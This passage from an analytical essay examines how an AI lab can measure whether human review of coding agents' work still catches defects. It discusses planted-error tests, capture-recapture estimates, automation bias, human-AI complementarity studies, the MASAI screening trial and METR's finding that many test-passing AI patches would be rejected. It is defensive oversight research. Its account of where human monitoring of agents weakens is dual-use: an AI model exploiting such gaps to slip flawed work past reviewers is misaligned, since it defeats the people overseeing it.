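The high success rate for monitoring also affects review, because watching a training run is a way of checking work. If an agent watches the run and misses a problem, the researcher may never get the warning that would have made her look. People can then intervene less often because they hear about fewer problems.

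### Where the researchers' time goes

OpenAI tracks researchers' contributions to each research area in workweeks. Contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any area, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI linked the growth to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face. It describes the tally as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of hours. The tally doesn't separate time spent reading agents' work from time spent on other work.

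The amount of agent activity puts a rough upper limit on how much attention a researcher can give each hour of agent work. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). A researcher who supervised agents for a full eight-hour day could therefore spend about ten minutes on each hour of their work, and one who supervised for two hours could spend less than three minutes.

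Much of an agent's running time needs no supervision, because the agent may only be waiting for a job to finish. Ten minutes of attention could also be enough for an hour of work that ends in one short result. But for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, so many of them have to divide their attention during the busiest part of the day.

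A lab should also look at review time separately for its heaviest users of agents, because they could leave almost all of the agents' work unread without affecting the median. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Heavier users don't necessarily have ten times as much to read, since they may have chosen more expensive models.

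OpenAI's researchers also seem to ask each other for help less often. OpenAI reported in September that several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined. Agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting and probably save researchers a lot of time. But a colleague who comes to fix a crashed run may also look at the experiment itself. In the example with the duplicate documents, that colleague might have asked why one model would finish so much earlier than the other.

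## Tests with planted errors

A lab can't count all the defects in its real work, but it can plant a known number of errors. If it hides 40 errors in changes awaiting review and reviewers find 12, their detection rate for those errors is 30%.

Such a test could show whether the reviewers in the earlier example caught fewer defects because the AI had improved or because they were reading less carefully. The lab would divide their 6 catches by their detection rate for planted errors. The estimate would be about 20 real defects at a detection rate of 30%, and 80 at a rate of 7.5%. Both estimates assume that reviewers find planted and real errors equally often, which is the most doubtful part of the method.

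### How a lab would run a test

The lab needs realistic defects, and the best source is probably bugs that its own checks missed. An engineer can put a recently fixed bug back into a similar change. A lab without a list of such bugs can alter working code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners. Their faults left the code valid Python but made it do the wrong thing, for example by using the wrong variable or calling the wrong function. At least two experts should agree that each item is a defect, and on how much damage it would do, before anything is planted.

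Which errors to plant also depends on the order of the checks. If an AI reviewer reads every change first, the lab should plant errors that the AI reviewer misses, since people would rarely see the others. If people and the AI reviewer read the same version, the lab doesn't need to select errors this way, and it can also measure the overlap, meaning the share of the errors found by people that the AI reviewer finds too. If people find 12 of the 40 planted errors and the AI reviewer finds 8 of those 12, the overlap is two thirds. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a similar test of whether an AI reviewer misses more of the defects in code written by the same model or a related one.

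Next the lab picks changes at random and inserts the errors into them at a known rate, say 40 of every 1,000 changes. An engineer who chose the changes by hand might prefer short, simple ones, where reviewers catch more errors. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling a revision as written by a person or by an AI made no clear difference.

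A small test gives only a very rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 6 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. If they find 30 of 100, the range narrows to 22% to 40%. Showing the same few errors to more people doesn't solve this, because the lab learns a lot about those errors and little about others. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) had this problem with AI reviewers. An apparent improvement in finding planted defects disappeared after a correction for repeated runs on the same eight cases. With so few cases, even five wins and no losses would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

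Review then goes ahead as normal, with no extra time and no hint about which changes contain an error. Someone then scores the review using rules the lab wrote down in advance. A comment like "I don't like this function" shouldn't count as finding a bug in it, but a question that would lead the agent to the bug probably should. The lab also has to count false alarms on unaltered changes, because a reviewer who objected to everything would find every planted error.

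Finally, the lab has to remove every planted error, including the ones that reviewers found. The safest way is to have the code hosting software block any change on the list of planted errors from being merged, whatever the reviewer decides. The lab then tells the reviewer and restores the original. It should also check that no agent has copied the faulty code into other work. If the error is in a research plan, the lab has to remove it before the experiment starts. A planted flaw that reached the training runs would waste computing time, and one that reached the final report could mislead the whole lab.

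### Medical journals and airports

Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way for decades. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had accepted, and the reviewers who read it mentioned about two on average. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger test that Schroter and colleagues ran in 2008. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

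The papers were reports of randomized trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Such reports have to meet well-known requirements, so the reviewers should have known what to look for. But the 30% detection rate may understate how useful the reviewers were. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop there, and rejecting the paper also keeps the other eight errors out of the journal. A lab can avoid this problem by planting only one error in each change.

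Journals can also use planted errors to test whether they can improve their reviewers. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, one journal's reviewers spotted slightly more errors after receiving a training package, but the improvement was gone six months later.

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fake. Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

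The 88% detection rate for planted images is not a reliable estimate of how often screeners find real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure appears to come from undercover tests in the US, which covered the whole checkpoint and not just the X-ray machine, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is so large that planted images may well be easier to find than real threats.

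### People checking AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the kind of review that AI labs rely on. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They arranged for the agent's code to be correct in two tasks, to fail the automated checks in two others, and to pass the checks despite a planted defect in the remaining two. They warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

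Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 planted defects that had passed the checks. Nearly all of them did some checking of their own, but many checked the wrong thing.

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
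| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this route. In 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Rerunning an example that contained no refund could not have exposed the billing error. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, participants still rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A lab would have learned almost nothing about what its reviewers had missed by asking how sure they were. Time spent was more informative. Tasks with a fixed defect took 10.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.8, though part of that difference is the time it takes to fix something.

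Researchers at an AI lab would probably do better than these participants. Participants who rated themselves as advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. But the tasks were easier than reviewing most research code, because each involved a single function and came with a written list of requirements.

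Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, used real errors made by language models. They asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

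The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. A lab needs to know the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because if the programmers had also rejected 49% of the correct assertions, they would have done no better than guessing.

The programmers did no better overall when the assertion came with a written explanation. Poor explanations made them more confident than they were with no explanation, and less accurate than they were with good ones. Agents usually describe their own changes in the pull request, so a lab that plants an error should include a description that matches it, as a mistaken agent would. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Today's models probably make mistakes that are harder to spot.

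Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted errors at an even earlier stage, while people were still writing the code. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, they gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested the next line and was designed to sometimes suggest a wrong one, such as counting down where the program had to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the wrong ones. This is partly to be expected, because anyone who accepts every suggestion will accept the errors too.

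The students who rejected more of the wrong suggestions did only slightly better on the task, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the other students may have accepted a wrong suggestion and corrected it later. Similarly, an engineer who misses a planted error in review might have noticed it when she first ran the code. The detection rate covers only the review itself, so a lab still has to find out what later checks would have caught.

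### Rare errors are easier to miss

Most of these tests contained far more errors than real work does. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code was wrong in four of six tasks. If agents at a lab make a serious mistake in one change out of 50, the lab's reviewers may do much worse than the reviewers in these tests.

This is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues found it in visual search experiments in 2005. Later studies found it in searches for driving hazards, for signs of disease in mammograms and skin images, and for targets in moving displays, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are normally rare in this kind of work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America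 have cancer.

Psychologists suggest that people may miss rare targets because they give up sooner when they rarely find anything, need stronger evidence before they call something a target, or let their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the images and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. All three could plausibly happen to someone reviewing a long run of pull requests without errors.

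Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar pattern with code. Participants fixed 12 of 24 planted defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people. If it holds up, a single good result from the agent may be enough to make people check less carefully.

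When the detection rate falls as code improves, the danger is that the lab keeps assuming the old rate and gives its agents riskier work on that basis. The lower rate isn't dangerous in itself, because better code also has fewer defects to miss.

The effect also complicates the test, because planting errors makes errors less rare. If 20 of 1,000 changes have a real defect and the lab plants errors in another 40, the share of defective changes triples to 6%. Reviewers who notice the increase may read more carefully, and the measured detection rate will then be higher than their usual one.

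*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* shows that this happens in visual search. In one experiment, people looked for the letters T and O among similar shapes. They found 68.7% of the targets normally and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. The extra trials helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common.

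People improved only at finding the kind of target they had come to expect. In another of the experiments, when every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O. Similarly, if a lab planted only small logical slips, its reviewers might learn to look for those. Their scores would rise, but they'd be no more likely to notice that two models had trained for different lengths of time.

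For a lab that mainly wants good review, the added vigilance is welcome. In Wolfe and colleagues' later experiments, adding extra targets with feedback was the only one of seven remedies that worked, although it also led to more false alarms. Adding another reader may help as much, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

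A lab can make the measurement more accurate by planting fewer errors. With 10 per 1,000 changes, the share of defective changes would rise only from 2% to 3%, but the lab would need 10,000 changes to collect 100 results. It could also plant errors only in randomly chosen weeks and count the real defects reviewers catch every week. If they catch noticeably more real defects in the weeks with planted errors, the measured detection rate is too high for the other weeks.

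### Estimating how many real defects are left

A planted-error test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Capture-recapture, a companion method, uses real defects. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that the method began as a way to count animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Researchers first applied the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

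In a lab, two reviewers would read the same changes without seeing each other's comments. Suppose one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which is half. If she also finds half of all the defects, her 15 are half of the total, so there are 30. The general formula is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. Together they found 25 different defects (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain.

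The formula works if one reviewer's finding a defect doesn't affect how likely it is that the other found it too. In practice, the two are usually related. Suppose the code has another 15 defects that neither reviewer could recognize, perhaps because neither knows how a certain training library handles missing data. Their lists would be the same, and so would the estimate of 30, but the code would have 45 defects, with 20 still to find.

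The estimate can be too low even when reviewers have no complete blind spot. In the invented example below, each reviewer independently finds 80% of the easy defects and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Easy defects | Hard defects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Found by each reviewer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both | 16 | 1 | 17 |

The formula gives 30 × 30 / 17, or about 53 defects, when there are 125. Both reviewers find the easy defects, so their findings overlap a lot and they appear to have found most of the defects.

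The estimate can also be far too high if one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on statistics, because they'll find few of the same errors. Pairing a person with an AI reviewer might cause this problem, since the AI reviewers in the study by Yang and colleagues raised few of the concerns that people had about agents' instruction files. Two AI reviewers from the same developer would be more likely to miss the same errors and make the code look cleaner than it is.

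Tests of the method on software documents support these worries. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used real defects in requirements documents from a student course. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Paying four people to read every change would defeat the purpose of having agents write the code, but a lab could afford it for a small random sample.

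### Are planted errors too easy?

The difficulty of the planted errors can matter more than the skill of the reviewers. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the planted defects in one task and 75% in another. The researchers had not noticed such a difference when they piloted the tasks. AI reviewers in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending on the reviewing model and how much outside knowledge a bug required. Nothing in the code itself showed that one of the bugs was an error. This bug made an aircraft due for maintenance only after it had reached its limits on both flying hours and flights, although reaching either limit should have been enough.

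A lab could therefore get almost any score it liked by choosing which bugs to plant. Reusing defects that earlier reviewers missed makes cheating harder, but those defects are probably more difficult to catch than average. A fairer set would also include defects that reviewers caught. The lab should publish the results for each type of defect separately, and it should use defects of similar difficulty when it compares two groups of reviewers or two periods.

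Capture-recapture offers a partial check on whether planted errors are too easy to find. It usually overestimates the share of real defects that reviewers find, because it tends to miss the hard ones. If reviewers find an even larger share of the planted errors than that estimate, the planted errors are almost certainly too easy.

Reviewers may also recognize a planted error as a fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images that their airport's system had produced by adding fake threats. The screeners judged 34% to look wrong or to show an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats added to bags and 65% for threats added to loose items in trays. Some of the 88% detection rate may therefore reflect screeners' skill at spotting bad editing.

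Planted errors are easier to disguise in code, because the agent can write the faulty version itself, in its usual style and with its usual comments. Afterward, the lab can test how well the errors were disguised by showing reviewers a mix of altered and unaltered changes and asking which ones it altered. If they guess no better than chance, their scores aren't inflated by an ability to recognize planted errors.

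General suspicion is harder to prevent. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of planted defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that, but one participant reported checking more thoroughly because "there might be a trap in the questions." If the lab plants errors all year round, this suspicion at least becomes part of normal working conditions, so the test doesn't measure reviewers when they are more alert than usual.

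### Would reviewers put up with it?

Code reviewers acting in good faith can reasonably object when someone wastes their time on purpose. In 2021, the maintainers of Linux banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed patches without permission. Hutchison and colleagues also gave students wrong suggestions without warning them, because a warning would have spoiled the test, but they had approval from a university ethics board and the students had agreed to take part in a study.

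A lab doesn't need that much secrecy. It can tell everyone that it plants errors without saying where or when. It can also reveal each error as soon as the review is over, and report results only for whole teams. Airports tie each screener's retraining to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the fake images look like. Even so, screeners have said that the system makes their work more engaging.

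### Planting a flaw in a plan

Most of the evidence on AI-written work concerns small bugs, while the most serious mistakes in research are often in the design. A bad design is harder to plant than a wrong variable, but medical researchers have done it. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers put ten deliberate errors in statistics and research methods into each of five published papers, with the authors' permission. The papers included randomized trials, an observational study and a study of a diagnostic test.

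Planting an error in the plan for the experiment on duplicate documents would take only a small edit. If the agent had planned to train both models for the same number of steps, the lab could change this to one pass through each dataset and send the plan to the researcher. If she approved it, the lab would tell her before the agent launched anything, so the test would take a few minutes of her time and use no computing time. The lab has to make the edit after the agent finishes writing, because a good agent might notice the flaw and correct it.

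The bigger problem is that there are few plans to alter. If a team reviews 20 plans a month and two of them contain planted errors, it would take ten months to get 20 results, which give only a very rough detection rate. The lab could get results faster by having researchers review altered plans from old projects, but the researchers would know it was an exercise and would probably read more carefully.

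Planted-error tests also miss some bad plans, because the tests need an answer key and there usually isn't one for the choice of what to study next. If the researcher thinks duplicates are a waste of time and would rather study how the model handles long documents, two experts might well disagree about whether she is right.

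## Comparisons with and without the human reviewer

A planted-error test measures how many errors reviewers find, but not whether their review improves the finished work. Measuring that requires comparing results with and without people, as chess tournaments did when they let engines enter alone.

### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task.

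On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from people with AI would beat one from the better of the two alone about 44% of the time.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but adding people made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same setup and an equally accurate AI for both.

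| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right. The experiments did not test this directly.

A lab that checks only whether human review changes outcomes could miss that the review is making them worse. With the hotel reviews, people changed many answers, but the AI would have done four points better without them.

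Agents now write better code than many of the people who review it, so the result for stronger AI is more relevant to a lab. It may not fully apply there, because about 85% of the measured effects came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this could be chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

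The shortfall has since reappeared with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect experiments with generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

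Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in this analysis came with a measurement of the AI alone. Most of the research can therefore show how much AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI does by itself. The belief in centaurs, or human-AI teams, persisted because of the same gap.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a medical trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the researchers had not tested GPT-4 alone, they would have concluded that it was not much use for diagnosis.

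People can still improve on a capable model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, but that model is more than two years old.

### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

A reviewer can only improve the AI's work where she is right and the AI is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

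| Out of 100 questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8 | 12.7 |
| People wrong | 15.5 | 22.0 |

The AI, a Claude Sonnet model, scored 65.3% and people scored 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. The researchers tried to choose between the answers, mostly by how confident each side was, but this did not help on average. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone with similar methods.

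People corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they could see its suggestions. In one version, Shi and colleagues showed them the AI's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. On questions the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without the suggestions to 20.6% with them, so they could have corrected about 7 errors per 100 questions instead of 12.7. Their overall accuracy barely changed because they did better on questions the AI got right, so a lab that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. The comparison was not randomized, and the researchers don't claim that seeing the answers caused all of the loss.

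Someone who reviews AI-written code has to see the AI's answer, but she could keep some independence by deciding what she expects before she opens it. In the experiment about duplicate documents, the researcher might note how she would make the comparison fair before reading the agent's plan.

How an AI reviewer presents its findings may also matter. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people relied too much on an AI fact-checking assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. People trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence. An AI code reviewer could similarly point to a suspicious line and the output of a test without declaring the change safe.

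Shi and colleagues also found that people's errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than the errors of two models from different developers correlated with each other (0.60). This supports keeping a human reviewer as one of the checks, even one who is less accurate than a second AI reviewer. But the researchers chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, so people would probably find fewer AI errors to correct in routine code.

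### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events in a simplified flight simulation, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

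Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events the aid would have missed, compared with 65% for students who had it. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions on average. They still scored higher overall, at 89% compared with 84%, because the aid was usually right.

An AI reviewer could have the same effect on people who review code, so a lab can't assume that the detection rate it measured without the AI reviewer still holds once they start using it. Radiologists show a similar effect. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers found 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39% with help from an AI that had missed those cancers.

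Skitka's second experiment tested ways to reduce automation bias in 144 students. Adding a second person, telling students that they had to verify the aid's instructions, and displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no significant difference. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed when the aid didn't announce them.

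Accountability may help if people feel it, but it seems hard to impose. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with, so this doesn't show that a lab could get the same result by naming a person responsible for each pull request.

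*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested incentives in an experiment with 180 people. One type of incentive reduced over-reliance on AI advice and improved the results, but fixed incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task.

Making it easier to disagree might also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Disagreeing also takes more work in code review, where approving takes one click but objecting takes a written comment and usually another round of review. Spinellis writes in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who don't understand the code will get stuck if they try to write a change themselves, but they can still approve one.

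### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

The closest large test of removing a human reviewer is the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard process or to one supported by AI. In the AI-supported group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

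The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. These are the trial's equivalent of escaped defects. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Sánchez gives the detection figures from an earlier analysis.

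| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI-supported group. If the standard process takes two readings per scan, the AI-supported group averaged about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten of its scans had only one human reader.

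The trial didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The group with AI support had 82 and the other group had 93, which is compatible with a range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result only just met that standard. Even with more than 100,000 women, the estimate is imprecise because interval cancers are rare.

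For most scans, then, the second radiologist's contribution was small enough for the AI to replace it. We can't tell how much of the result came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the scans. More importantly, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial didn't test removing the last human reader. It would support a lab in going from two human approvals to one on low-risk changes, but not in removing human approval altogether.

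The trial is consistent with the small study of ten readers, because AI support can make radiologists worse at finding the cancers the AI misses and still increase the total they find, if the AI misses few. A lab needs to measure both effects, because the cases an AI reviewer misses may include the most damaging ones.

### Changes that passed the tests

For code, the best comparison measures how much AI-written work people would reject after it passes automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

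Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR used that figure as the maximum a model could reasonably reach. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score would be 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. The result was similar when METR also counted every change that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being ready, so the maintainers' standards probably don't fully explain the rejections.

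The correction is imprecise because it depends on only 47 changes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected score in the example between 43% and 63%.

Human reviewers would therefore have changed many outcomes decided by tests alone, but not every rejection was right. The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. They also worked without their usual automated tools, and the agents could not respond to feedback, which might have fixed many of the problems. The study also had no AI reviewer, which might have caught some of the same faults.

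The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current agents may do much better. METR's earlier results suggest how fast agents can improve, though the tasks were harder. In August 2025, METR reviewed 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including four that passed the tests, and found none ready to merge.

A lab could repeat the study with its current agents. It would take changes that have passed both its tests and its AI reviewer, mix in human-written changes that the team had accepted, and hide who wrote each one. Experts would then need to check the changes that human reviewers rejected to see how many had a serious fault.

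### A holdout for low-risk changes

A holdout would directly measure how human review affects escaped defects. The lab first decides which changes are safe enough to include, such as internal scripts and refactoring with good test coverage. It should leave out anything that affects security, agent monitoring or expensive training runs. Once a change is finished, software randomly assigns it to human review or automated checks alone. Both groups go through the same tests and AI reviewer.

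The agent and the engineer who submits the change shouldn't know the assignment in advance, or they might take more care with some changes than with others. This also means the holdout can't show how many errors people avoid because they expect a review. To measure that effect, the lab would have to tell some teams beforehand that nobody will review their changes.

After a few months, experts look for defects in both groups without seeing the review comments or knowing which changes a person reviewed. They also use records of incidents and reverts, and trace each defect to the change that introduced it. A change that reviewers rejected stays in the human-review group and counts as having no escaped defect, because leaving it out would remove some of the reviewers' most useful decisions from the comparison. The lab should separately count the good changes that reviewers rejected and the time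 authors spent waiting.

The main obstacle is the number of changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with an escaped defect in the two groups.

| With human review | Without it | Changes needed per group |
|---|---|---|
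| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 2% | 2.8% | 5,700 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 81,000 |

The last two rows correspond to the invented reviewers, who at first caught 8 defects per 1,000 changes that nothing else would have caught, but only 2 a year later. The 2% with human review is an assumption. When their contribution shrinks to a quarter of its original size, the lab needs about 14 times as many changes to detect it. A holdout is therefore much better for confirming that review helps a lot than for tracking a decline towards zero.

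The comparison needs even more changes if some of them are related. If an agent splits one task into ten pull requests, the same misunderstanding may affect all ten, so the lab should assign them to the same group and count them as little more than one result.

A lab with thousands of agents may find it easy to merge this many changes, but hard to check them. If an expert needs half an hour per change, checking the 4,600 changes for the first row would take 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The lab could rely on incidents and reverts alone, but it would miss the defects that nobody noticed.

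If the lab finds no significant difference, it can't conclude that human review adds nothing. It should decide beforehand how much harm it would accept, as the MASAI researchers did. If 1% of changes have an escaped defect with or without human review, the lab would need about 6,200 changes per group to rule out that skipping review raises that rate by more than half a percentage point.

Skipping some reviews can also change how people do the rest. If half of the low-risk changes no longer need a human reviewer, people have more time for the other half and may read them more carefully than usual. The holdout would then make ordinary review look better than it is. Holding out only one change in ten would reduce this effect, but the lab would need more changes in total.

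### Comparing the versions before and after review

A lab that doesn't want to merge unreviewed code can have people review every change and save a copy of each one just before its review. Experts later compare the saved copy with the reviewed version, without knowing which is which. The lab should save the copy after the tests and the AI reviewer have finished and the agent has fixed what they found. Otherwise people will get credit for catching defects that the other checks would have caught.

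Comparing each change before and after review requires far fewer changes than the holdout. Suppose that 2% of changes are defective before review and 1% afterward, because reviewers remove the defect from 11 changes in every 1,000 and introduce a defect into one other. The lab would need about 940 changes to detect this difference, compared with 4,600 for the holdout. If review alters only a fifth of the 940, experts have to read about 190 before-and-after pairs, because the rest are identical.

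The method also works for risky changes, where review probably matters most, and for research plans. For the experiment on duplicates, an expert could compare the plan that includes equal training with the one that doesn't, and judge which is fairer before anyone runs either.

Its weakness is that the version before review is never used, so its defects can't show up as user complaints or crashes. The result depends entirely on what the experts notice, and they may miss the same problems as the reviewers. Skipping review for a small sample of safe changes could show whether the experts' judgments match the defects that later appear in practice.

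### When people choose what enters the trial

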